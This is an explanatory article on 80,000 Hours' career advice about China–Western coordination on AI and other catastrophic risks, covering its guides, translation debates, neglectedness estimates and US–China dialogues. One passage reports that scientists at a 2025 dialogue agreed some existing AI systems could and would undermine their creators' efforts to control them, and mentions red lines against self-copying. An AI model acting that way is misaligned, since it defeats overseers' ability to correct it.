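# 80,000 Hours on careers in China–Western coordination on AI and other catastrophic risks

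## What has 80,000 Hours advised about China since 2018, and what has it changed?

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. It publishes career reviews, produces a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. In its half-year update for late 2025, it reported a staff of 50 and described AI as the most pressing issue facing society.

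Since February 2018, 80,000 Hours has also encouraged people to become experts on China because of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide harm from something like an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over advanced AI. China has a large influence on how these dangers develop, and 80,000 Hours thinks too few people understand both the dangers and the country. It hopes people who understand both will help Chinese and Western actors coordinate, whether by exchanging information, signing a binding treaty or something in between.

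Most of this advice is on three pages. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a general guide from 2018, covers AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career review from 2022, covers only AI safety (technical research on making AI systems behave as intended) and AI governance (the laws, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use AI). *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, from 2023, treats knowledge of China as a skill to combine with another, such as research or policy work.

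| Page | First published | Last listed update | Rating | Stated depth of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 guide | February 2018 | December 2023 | Recommended | Medium |
| AI review | 2022 | February 2026 | Sometimes recommended, depending on personal fit | Shallow |
| Emerging-power page | October 2023 | December 2023 | None | None given |

"Recommended" means that the path may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. "Sometimes recommended" means that it will be the best option for some people, if they fit it especially well. So 80,000 Hours endorses the path in the 2018 guide more strongly and claims to have researched it more deeply, but it has lately done far more to keep the AI review up to date. In November 2026 its website's main menu still listed the AI review among the AI careers but did not list the 2018 guide. Anyone choosing a career now should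 probably treat the AI review as the current advice, and the guide's "Recommended" as a judgement from several years ago.

### The 2018 guide

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the guide with Brian Tse. They first called it *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. On 1 March 2018, Todd announced it on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, as a new career path for "China specialists". A China specialist knows China, knows a major global problem such as AI or biological risk, and has ties to effective altruism. Todd and Tse wrote that organisations in the movement wanted advice on China but struggled to find anyone with that combination. 80,000 Hours therefore added the role to its list of priority paths.

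Advisers needed ties to the movement because an organisation has to trust an adviser and share a vocabulary with them before it can use their advice. Todd and Tse also thought that foreign policy experts often think in terms of national interest, whereas effective altruists try to help all people equally. The condition was still demanding, since expertise on China alone would not have met it.

The list of career steps drew on research by an expert whom 80,000 Hours had commissioned to spend several weeks on Chinese careers. The expert had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Hong Kong and had worked on China projects for several organisations close to the movement. 80,000 Hours called the result "very preliminary".

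Todd and Tse aimed the path at people interested in China who are better at the humanities than at quantitative work. They steered strong quantitative researchers towards technical AI research or biological risk, and practical all-rounders towards grantmaking or operations. Readers who were unsure could study in China for a month to see how interesting they found it. They thought Chinese citizens should ideally have already volunteered or interned with the movement's organisations.

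That profile fits the later AI review less well. Several of the jobs there are in technical research. Even for governance research at Chinese think tanks and universities, 80,000 Hours now says that employers typically prefer degrees in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to degrees in the humanities. A reader with good Mandarin and a history degree would find more encouragement in the 2018 guide than in the job list that has partly replaced it. For that reader, translation and work at Western think tanks remain more natural options.

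Todd and Tse ranked Russia below China because it has a weaker technology industry, a much smaller economy and slower growth, and so seemed unlikely to lead in AI or biotechnology. They also thought India was much less likely than China to shape new technologies, and pointed out that its many English speakers could already fill much of the gap in knowledge. Their reasoning about India is sensible as far as it goes, but their reasoning about Russia leaves out its nuclear arsenal, even though the guide counts nuclear security among its concerns.

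80,000 Hours has never ruled out specialising in countries other than China. It has a separate page on Russia and India, *Specialist in emerging global powers*, with the rating "Sometimes recommended — under-researched". There it adds that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates may influence AI through their capital and energy, but that neither competes at anywhere near China's level. It also advises most Western citizens to avoid travelling to Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

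### Why it advised against outreach in China

Todd and Tse did not want their readers to go to China and promote effective altruism, because they thought attempts to build a broad movement there would probably be unhelpful. They were worried about what they call lock-in. Articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change, so a wrong message can spoil years of later work. They had seen this in the early years of 80,000 Hours. Many people in Britain and America still believed it was mainly about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, even though it had repeatedly told them otherwise.

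Mistakes have worse consequences in China. The one-party government censors what people publish and is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from below. 80,000 Hours warned that if the authorities blacklist an organisation, the setback is nearly irreversible.

The existing English material was also a poor fit for China. Much of it urged people to donate to charities in Africa, but giving to international causes is much rarer in China, and the government bars foreign nonprofits from raising funds there. Chinese writers also rely more on history and old quotations. Todd and Tse suggested that to explain the idea of helping everyone impartially, it might be better to quote Mozi, a philosopher who wrote of "universal concern" around 400 BC, than the modern philosopher Peter Singer.

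Their best evidence came from the translation of two key terms. The first Chinese rendering of "effective altruism" was 有效利他主义. Its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign. It also sounded like a political ideology, since its last two characters correspond to "-ism" and also end the Chinese words for socialism and communism. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese name of the video game series *Resident Evil*, which is an unhelpful association for a lecture on human survival.

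They proposed building a few strong connections with experts in China. If a Chinese counterpart to effective altruism ever existed, people with a deep understanding of the country would have to develop its materials from scratch.

### The dispute over translation

A few days later, Todd extended the argument to other languages in a forum post, *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). By then he had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic conversational Chinese. He repeated the points about lock-in and the difficulty of finding the right words, and added that the English texts were out of date, so translating them would spread the old version to new readers. He thought *Doing Good Better*, the movement's best-known introduction, focused too much on donations and global health, when he and his colleagues had come to see catastrophic risks as more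 urgent.

Todd also made a general case against mass outreach. He argued that a deeply involved person might put in ten times the effort of a casual supporter, for instance by donating 20 per cent of their income rather than 2, and might direct that effort ten times as effectively, which would give them a hundred times the impact. Both multipliers are illustrations for which he gave no measurements, so they explain the preference for a few committed people but provide little evidence for it.

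The resulting plan was slow. Organisers would start with friends and friends of friends and build a community of around 100 people. They would begin writing materials only after that, and would test them on people they knew before publishing anything. Todd thought French was fairly safe, and wanted to wait longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

David Moss objected the next day that most of these were arguments against mass media, and that one can translate a text without broadcasting it. He added that if Todd worried about distorted ideas, good translations should be safer than leaving each new group to make up its own version. Todd replied that in practice people who translate something then share it widely, and that translation could start on the side once a group had some experience. Moss was not persuaded. He knew organisers of small groups who wanted texts in their own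 language for their members, and he doubted that a group could grow to 100 people without such texts.

Moss has the stronger argument on the narrow question. A text for a twelve-person reading group does not lock a country into anything. Todd's reply is about what enthusiasts tend to do, and an organiser can choose not to do it.

Experience in the German-speaking countries supported Todd's view. An organiser from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, wrote on 10 March that the foundation had made several avoidable mistakes early on. It could hardly correct the impression that effective altruism was about donating to a short list of charities, or that it simply put Singer's philosophy into practice, and journalists kept bringing up Singer's views on infanticide. This is evidence of lock-in, even in a culture much closer to Britain's than China's is. But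 the organiser partly blamed the fact that publishers had translated two introductory books into German while most of the advanced material remained in English, which is as much a reason to translate more as to translate less.

A Czech organiser reported a better experience. The Czech group had gone ahead, the press coverage had been reasonably accurate, and with more waiting the group might have lost its core members to other pursuits. Building connections with the English-speaking core first, as Todd wanted, was also expensive, since a single conference in Oxford would have cost more than the organiser's monthly disposable income from academic work. Todd answered that the Czechs had begun with a core of native speakers who already knew the movement well. Both agreed that China was a much harder case.

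The most telling comment for China came from a Chinese national living in the West, who broadly agreed with Todd but pointed to a risk in his alternative. As far as the commenter knew, the Chinese government closely monitors recruitment by foreign social movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had reported that police monitored their meetings, limited them to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed those involved. The commenter did not know whether this was still true or would apply to effective altruists. If so, the quiet, personal approach that Todd recommended as the safe option would carry its own political risks, which neither the post nor the 2018 guide addresses.

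Todd returned to the thread in January 2022. He thought he might have been too negative about smaller and culturally closer countries, and wished he had stressed how important it was to reach new languages at all. He was now more in favour of expansion, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. He still thought it was best to build a capable native-language team first and then invest heavily in it.

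By August of that year, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, on keeping AI under human control, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, on existential risk, had appeared in Chinese. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* (2022), gpcn reported that the growing group of people working on China and global priorities had helped with the translations. More translations were to follow, but gpcn still thought it wise to avoid broad outreach. Two prominent figures at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence endorsed the Chinese *Human Compatible*, according to a talk quoted in the forum thread *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* (2022).

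One forum commenter has since complained, with what reads like sarcasm, that Todd's caution delayed most translation into Chinese for many years. When someone asked on the forum LessWrong in October 2020, *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?*, one person answered by quoting Todd's post at length as a reason for care. Another pointed out that books are usually translated because a local publisher buys the rights, which has little to do with advice on a forum. Nobody has shown that a particular translation would have come out sooner without Todd. The two translations that did come out were of long books, the format he had recommended.

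The main shortage may have been of people rather than texts. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a critic wrote that Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years trying to build a field of AI safety and had failed. The critic attributed this mainly to a lack of people who could move between the Western movement and Chinese technical circles, roughly the people Todd and Tse had asked for in 2018.

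On its emerging-power page, 80,000 Hours still urges a lot of care in writing about effective altruism in China, but it has dropped most of that caution when the subject is AI. In its AI review, it recommends jobs translating work on AI and cites the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible* as a success.

### How the AI review changed

80,000 Hours lists the AI review in its archive as updated in February 2026. The case for the path is largely the same as in the earlier text, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, apart from newer examples of Chinese interest in AI safety. The practical advice changed much more.

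The old review grouped jobs by how much citizenship mattered. It listed safety research at Chinese companies and universities, and governance research at Chinese think tanks, as most suitable for people of Chinese citizenship or heritage. Citizenship mattered less for translation, research on cooperation and work at long-term research groups. 80,000 Hours said it was unclear how relevant citizenship was for policy jobs at AI companies anywhere and for China analysts at Western think tanks.

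80,000 Hours has replaced the three groups with a single list and a separate discussion of whether one needs to be Chinese. It says firm requirements are rare, except in jobs that need a security clearance. Citizenship matters most for work close to the Chinese government. 80,000 Hours has become more encouraging to foreigners about technical jobs, and mentions the K visa, which China introduced in October 2025 to let foreign scientists and engineers work there more flexibly. It still expects anyone based in China to need strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture.

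80,000 Hours has updated its lists of employers, which were badly out of date. It named four companies in the old review (Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and RealAI) and now names nine, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. The university list now also includes a Peking University laboratory that works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and safety projects at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 80,000 Hours has also deleted a remark that people unwilling to leave China might struggle to find a mentor because the field there was so young.

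At the same time, 80,000 Hours has become much more wary of Chinese AI companies. The old review presented a safety job at one as a way to encourage safer development and, with seniority, to win colleagues over. 80,000 Hours now recommends such a job only under leaders who already care about the risks, because attitudes are otherwise hard to change from inside. It warns of "a substantial risk of harm", since an employee might speed up the technology and worsen the race between developers. It adds that some policy jobs may look beneficial but mostly help the company succeed. It also notes that the United States has placed trade restrictions on Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy, so a job at one of them could make it harder to work with American partners later.

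The old text already contained general warnings about doing harm. 80,000 Hours now attaches them to particular jobs and employers, where a reader with a job offer will see them.

### What it left alone

The 2018 guide has not had a comparable update. It still opens with "Last summer", meaning the summer of 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the guide, 80,000 Hours still ranks China behind the United States and Britain in AI development, and acknowledges that Britain is a contender only because DeepMind is headquartered in London. The guide's first example of a conference for building a network took place in June 2017.

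One outdated sentence in the guide could mislead someone making a decision. According to the guide, "there are no Chinese organisations that explicitly work on long-term AI safety", so readers must find other ways in, for instance by encouraging an interest in safety at ordinary companies. This contradicts the revised AI review, in which 80,000 Hours describes university laboratories in China that publish research on the risks of highly capable AI and lists a Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance among possible employers. The guide links to the AI review at this point, so readers who follow the link will find the correction.

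Somebody has edited the guide since November 2025, because it refers throughout to Coefficient Giving, the name that the funder Open Philanthropy adopted that month. But the old claims are still in place, and the November 2026 copy of 80,000 Hours' archive lists no update to the guide after December 2023.

The AI review also contains outdated material. 80,000 Hours still names Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, among the leading Western laboratories, and it leaves out Anthropic. It bases its claim that the field is neglected on an estimate of how many people were working on coordination with China "as of 2021".

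## Why does 80,000 Hours think more China expertise is needed?

The case in the AI review comes down to five claims:

- China has a large influence on most global catastrophic risks, and on AI above all.
- Safer AI benefits every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about, so each country tends to do too little.
- Developers who race to be first may cut corners on safety.
- The United States and China are rivals, so they will not coordinate without deliberate effort.
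- Few people work on the problem, so each extra person should make a large difference.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. In the 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours points out that China has nearly a fifth of the world's people, emits about 30 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide and is North Korea's largest trading partner. Yet three times as many American students were learning French as Chinese. But a country can be important without one more expert on it making a difference, so the argument depends mostly on the other four claims.

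### Why each country might do too little

80,000 Hours argues that lower risk from AI is a global public good, which means that nobody can be shut out of it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A country that slows down to be careful bears all the disadvantages but gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose there are two countries. Taking care costs a country 6 points in slower progress, and makes both countries safer by 4 points each. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

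| | B takes care | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| A does not | A gets 4, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

Country A is 2 points better off not taking care, whatever country B does. The same is true for B, so both end up with 0 points when they could have had 2 each by taking care. An agreement that takes more than 2 points from a careless country would make taking care the better choice, provided each side can check whether the other is complying.

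The result depends on the numbers, though. If taking care made each country safer by 7 points instead of 4, each would do it alone, since 7 is more than 6. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that great powers may sometimes be in this position, but that they may still provoke each other into racing if they act separately. Brian Tse co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 guide.

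80,000 Hours assumes that even a large country would capture only a small part of the value of preventing a catastrophe. That is hard to believe of a government that takes the danger seriously, because a catastrophe would kill its own citizens too. If governments do too little, it may be mainly because they doubt the danger or fear a rival more, not because they are free-riding. China specialists would still have a role, but more in explaining evidence than in brokering a bargain.

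### Why competition makes it worse

80,000 Hours acknowledges in its notes that drug companies also benefit from being first, and that regulation and legal liability help prevent a race to the bottom on safety in that industry. But no regulator has that kind of authority over both American and Chinese AI developers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company considers only its own share of the damage. In the main scenario, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

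Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so neither figure is a finding. The result about acting alone is more useful, because there is no common rule even within the United States. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord sets no limit on speed.

Governments may reason the same way companies do. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

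80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect the rivalry to last, though it acknowledges that scholars dispute both. The two governments have different ideologies, and some scholars think conflict becomes more likely when a rising power catches up with a dominant one. Jenny Xiao's *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* (2021) describes another obstacle to cooperation. According to the realist school of international relations, states care about how much they gain compared with their partners. In the table above, a country that cares only about its lead over the other gains nothing from an agreement, because its lead is zero whether both take care or neither does.

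Some coordination happens without deliberate effort. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Chinese institutions have also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the association's formation to people in China who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and treats it as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. The claim that coordination needs deliberate effort is therefore more convincing for binding limits on AI development than for the exchange of research.

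### Does the least careful country set the risk?

*International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks* (Ohl, 2021), an EA Forum post, argues that the China path could merit even more support than 80,000 Hours gave it. Ohl, who has no formal training in economics or international relations, treats AI and engineered pandemics as "weakest-link" problems, in which the least careful actor determines the risk for everyone. Eradicating smallpox is the model example, because one country with the virus could have reinfected the rest. The opposite is a "best-shot" problem, such as deflecting an asteroid, where one capable country can protect everyone.

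Using 80,000 Hours' scoring method, Ohl gave international cooperation on the two risks 14 for importance, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability. The importance score starts from Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe over the next century: about 10 per cent from AI and 3.3 per cent from engineered pandemics. Ohl guessed that better cooperation could prevent at least one in 20 of these catastrophes, which would lower the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points. The result depends almost entirely on that guess, which Ohl supports mainly with close calls from the Cold War.

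To estimate neglectedness, Ohl added up the budgets of eight Western organisations, which came to $57 million a year, and doubled the total to allow for related work elsewhere. The low score for tractability is based on how countries have cooperated in the past. They eradicated smallpox and protected the ozone layer when the benefits were clear and every country gained, but with AI, a government may hope to build a system that serves only its own values.

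The weakest-link model is too strict even when two countries are equally advanced. Suppose a careful country has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. If both build advanced AI, the total risk is about 2 per cent when both are careful, 11 per cent when one is careless and 19 per cent when both are. When only one is careless, it causes most of the risk, but the other's care still reduces the total.

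The model does not hold if one country is so far ahead that it finishes first and can stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. The total risk is then the leader's own 1 or 10 per cent, whatever the follower does. Ohl accepts this, and says that technical research in the leading project might then be a better investment than diplomacy. But if the leader cannot stop others, the follower still adds its own risk later.

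A lead may also change how both sides behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a two-player race. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just made one.

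If governments behave like this, a moderate American lead would make China less careful, and China's carelessness would still matter. But the evidence is weak. The results did not support the researchers' pre-registered hypotheses, and the effect of race position appeared only in later exploratory analysis, where it was statistically significant in one version and not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas the argument about AI concerns a danger to everyone.

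Blomquist and colleagues suggest that different models fit different problems: basic safety and monitoring are weakest-link problems, a technical breakthrough is a best-shot problem, and common standards need contributions from many countries. That seems right, and it narrows the case for China expertise, because a breakthrough in London would not need a treaty. Someone would still have to get Chinese developers to adopt it.

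### How few people work on this?

80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work full time on AI governance worldwide, and that fewer than 10 per cent of them work on coordination between China and the West. That implies fewer than 100 people, but a few lines later 80,000 Hours says "around 100", treating an upper limit as an estimate.

The 10 per cent figure comes from an October 2021 count at two Western organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Partnership on AI. Three of their 60 staff, including affiliates and fellows, worked on China-related topics. That is 5 per cent, which would give about 50 people rather than 100.

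Neither figure is very reliable. Those 60 people were not a random sample, and even if they had been, three in 60 would be compatible with a true share of about 1 to 14 per cent, or 10 to 140 people in a field of 1,000. "China-related topics" is also a broader category than coordination. The count is five years old and includes no Chinese institutions, although 80,000 Hours now recommends many of them as employers.

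A rough tally from September 2025 counted about 500 full-time staff in non-technical AI safety work, which includes governance and advocacy. Of these, it listed 31 at four organisations with an obvious connection to China or to international coordination: Concordia AI in Beijing, the Safe AI Forum in the United States, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the dates it lists, three of the four did not exist in October 2021. The tally relied partly on guesses, probably missed other Chinese groups, and does not show how many of the 31 work on coordination. The field is probably still small, but it has clearly grown since 2021, so 100 is no longer a reliable figure for its size.

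In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours wanted at least 10 people in effective altruism to have spent three years or more studying the relevant topics or living in China. It chose 10 so that several people could cover each main area. It suggested four for AI, two for biological risk, two for foreign relations and one for something else, though these add up to nine. To reach the target, it thought 30 or more people could seriously try the path and build a network of over 100 within two years.

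80,000 Hours called its targets a rough guess. It worked out how many people would be needed to cover a list of topics, but didn't estimate how many jobs employers would offer or how much one more expert would add. The guide still presents the targets as aims for the next few years, so a reader in 2026 can learn very little from them about whether the movement needs more China experts.

### Are there enough jobs?

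Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast, and Pradyumna Prasad made a related case on the EA Forum in 2022, mainly out of worry about a war between the United States and China. They estimated that only about 700 people outside the US government did research on China that could inform policy, and warned that some of their figures could be off by a factor of two. Some areas had almost no researchers. They knew of perhaps three people working on Chinese biotechnology, none of them from the angle of catastrophic risk.

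So far this supports 80,000 Hours, but Schneider and Prasad found that the main shortage was of entry-level jobs. By their estimate, think tanks and similar employers offered only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26. Many of these jobs required an expensive master's degree, and most graduates then had to intern for six months or more before getting a full-time offer. Schneider and Prasad proposed paying for more entry-level jobs, and estimated that $10 million over two years could double the number of young China analysts entering the field.

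Career advice cannot create those posts. If 25 openings already attract plenty of good applicants, another applicant mostly displaces someone else and adds only the difference in value between the two. That difference could be large if only the new applicant cares about catastrophic risk, but it is still much less than the value of an extra analyst. More funding might not be enough to create the posts either. One reviewer with almost a decade in junior and mid-level think-tank posts told Schneider and Prasad that little funding reaches junior staff, and that some senior scholars would see junior staff as a drain on their time.

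The case for the advice is stronger in government. A former CIA analyst told Schneider that the intelligence agencies' demand for work on China had grown faster than they could hire and train suitable people. The number of Americans studying in China had also been falling since 2010. More applicants with good Chinese could help in government, if they can get a security clearance.

### Why does it expect most people to have little impact?

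80,000 Hours is frank about the odds for any one person. To have a very large impact, someone would need to meet four conditions:

- They are in a position to influence important decisions about AI when those decisions come up.
- They have the judgement and expertise to push the decisions in a good direction.
- AI turns out to have major dangers or benefits.
- Coordination problems are solvable, but would not be solved anyway.

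80,000 Hours thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that all four conditions will hold, and expects the median person on this path to have little impact. It gives no probabilities. If, for illustration, the conditions were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of all four holding would be about 0.8 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it would be 24 per cent. The median person would have little impact in both cases, but the case for recommending the path would be very different.

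The last condition can fail either because the problem is intractable or because China and the US will coordinate without the reader's help. 80,000 Hours cites growing Chinese interest in AI safety as a sign that the problem is tractable, but that interest also makes it more likely that the two countries will coordinate anyway. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter was already covering talks on AI between the two governments ahead of a meeting between Xi and Trump.

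80,000 Hours still recommends the path to people who fit it well, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a reliable small one. This reasoning is sound in principle, but small changes in the odds can reverse the conclusion, and nobody knows the real odds that precisely. Suppose success would do 1,000 units of good, and a safer career would reliably do 5. If each of the four conditions has a 30 per cent chance of being met, the China path has an expected value of about 8, which is better than the safer career. At 25 per cent each, the expected value is about 4, which is worse. A 0.4 per cent chance of doing equally large harm would also reduce the 8 to about 4, and 80,000 Hours warns that people on this path could do harm.

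The argument also gives little reason to choose China work over other careers with a small chance of a large impact. 80,000 Hours says the requirements for having an outsized impact on this path are similar to those in US AI policy. A reader who could do either therefore needs a comparison of the two, which the AI review does not provide.

The other reason for the recommendation is that China expertise leaves people with "lots of backup options". That is plausible for someone who already speaks good Chinese, but less reassuring for a beginner. 80,000 Hours estimates that business-level written Chinese takes at least several years of hard study, and the think-tank jobs a beginner might fall back on include the roughly 25 openings a year that Schneider and Prasad counted.

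## Can China and the West coordinate on AI, and do dialogues help?

Coordination can take several forms, and some are much harder to ask of a rival than others.

| Form of coordination | What each side gives up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and testing methods | Some secrecy | Researchers already collaborate; the US government expects to exchange testing practices with China |
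| Warning each other about serious incidents | Some secrecy and some pride | Both governments agreed in September to set up a channel |
| Making matching declarations | Very little | One on nuclear weapons in 2024, an understanding on military AI in 2026 |
| Limiting development, with checks | Speed and a lot of secrecy | No agreement |

The public-good argument for China expertise is mainly about the last row, but nearly all the progress so far is in the other three.

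### Is China interested in AI safety?

80,000 Hours is still highly uncertain about how tractable coordination is, but it has updated its evidence of Chinese interest. The 2022 text of its AI review cited a 2020 survey of 49 Chinese researchers. About 35 (71 per cent) called concern about AI safety moderate and only three (6 per cent) called it significant, but 47 (96 per cent) favoured international conventions. Answering a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to a convention, and researchers don't negotiate treaties. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so 80,000 Hours was right to look for better evidence.

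The revised review relies on what Chinese officials and senior scientists have done since. Under rules that came into force in 2023, companies that offer generative AI must carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the government. This is the only item on the list that requires much of companies, and it shows that regulators can make Chinese developers submit to checks. But the rules cover services for the public, not models that companies develop and use internally, and much of their focus is on political content, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the ways that worry 80,000 Hours.

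China's AI governance framework 2.0, from 2025, is closer to those worries. It lists loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the serious threats from AI. That probably makes it easier for a Chinese researcher to get funding and approval for work on the subject. But the framework is guidance rather than law, so no company has to delay a model because of it.

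80,000 Hours also cites a statement by scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 and Premier Li Qiang's proposal for an international body to coordinate regulation of advanced AI. Li's proposal is weak evidence, because China would gain influence from a body it founded and can promote one without restraining its own companies. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. That looks more like seeking allies than preparing for a deal with Washington.

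There is good evidence that Chinese officials now know about catastrophic risks from AI and are willing to discuss them, but very little that they would slow AI development to reduce those risks.

### What does the Chinese association do?

80,000 Hours says that leading institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2024 to bring together academia, industry and think tanks to pursue safe AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates its launch to February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. This later date is probably more reliable, because the paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

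The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Those institutes test advanced models, but Singer and colleagues found that the association does no testing and mainly represents China in international discussions. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do test models, but the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a research network.

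Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that economic growth is still the government's more immediate priority. The association is useful to Western organisers of dialogues because its members have a mandate to attend, but it is much less useful to anyone who hopes to restrain Chinese companies.

### How unofficial dialogues work

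In a track-two dialogue, scientists, retired officials and think-tank researchers meet privately and speak only for themselves. They can discuss ideas that no government has approved, and ministers don't have to answer for the ones that fail. Afterwards they may publish a joint statement and brief the officials they know at home.

The best-known example in AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series organised by the Safe AI Forum. It began near Oxford in October 2023 and later moved to Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they agreed that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine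 their creators' efforts to control them.

Their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues think, because organisers of such meetings tend to invite people who are already worried. But some of the Chinese participants have unusually good access to power. Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China are often the main channel for policy ideas and frequently advise senior leaders. Prominent members of the Chinese association include Yao, former vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. An idea from a dialogue can therefore reach a senior official through someone the official already trusts. Singer and colleagues took a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that this group might be influencing the leadership.

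The route into the American government looked weaker. In 2025, Singer and colleagues noted that the administration was emphasising AI's opportunities over its dangers and that attitudes in both countries were hawkish.

Brian Tse, co-author of the 2018 guide, is a good example of where this career path can lead. He founded and runs Concordia AI, which published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and reported that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red line.

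Joint work like this is closer to a developer's everyday practice than a statement by eminent scientists is. But Tse is only one person, and 80,000 Hours did not choose Tse as a co-author at random. Tse also had to found an organisation to do this work, which is very different from applying for a job at one.

### What have the governments agreed?

Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise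 the whole relationship, as with earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw them as a matter of national security and technology. Someone who understood both the technology and Chinese diplomacy might have spotted this mismatch beforehand.

Official talks on AI then lapsed. In November 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the two governments were "barely talking at all", which was fair at the time but is now out of date.

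MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

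Later in September, Trump and Xi met again in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

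The incident channel could be valuable, but its basic rules are not public. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

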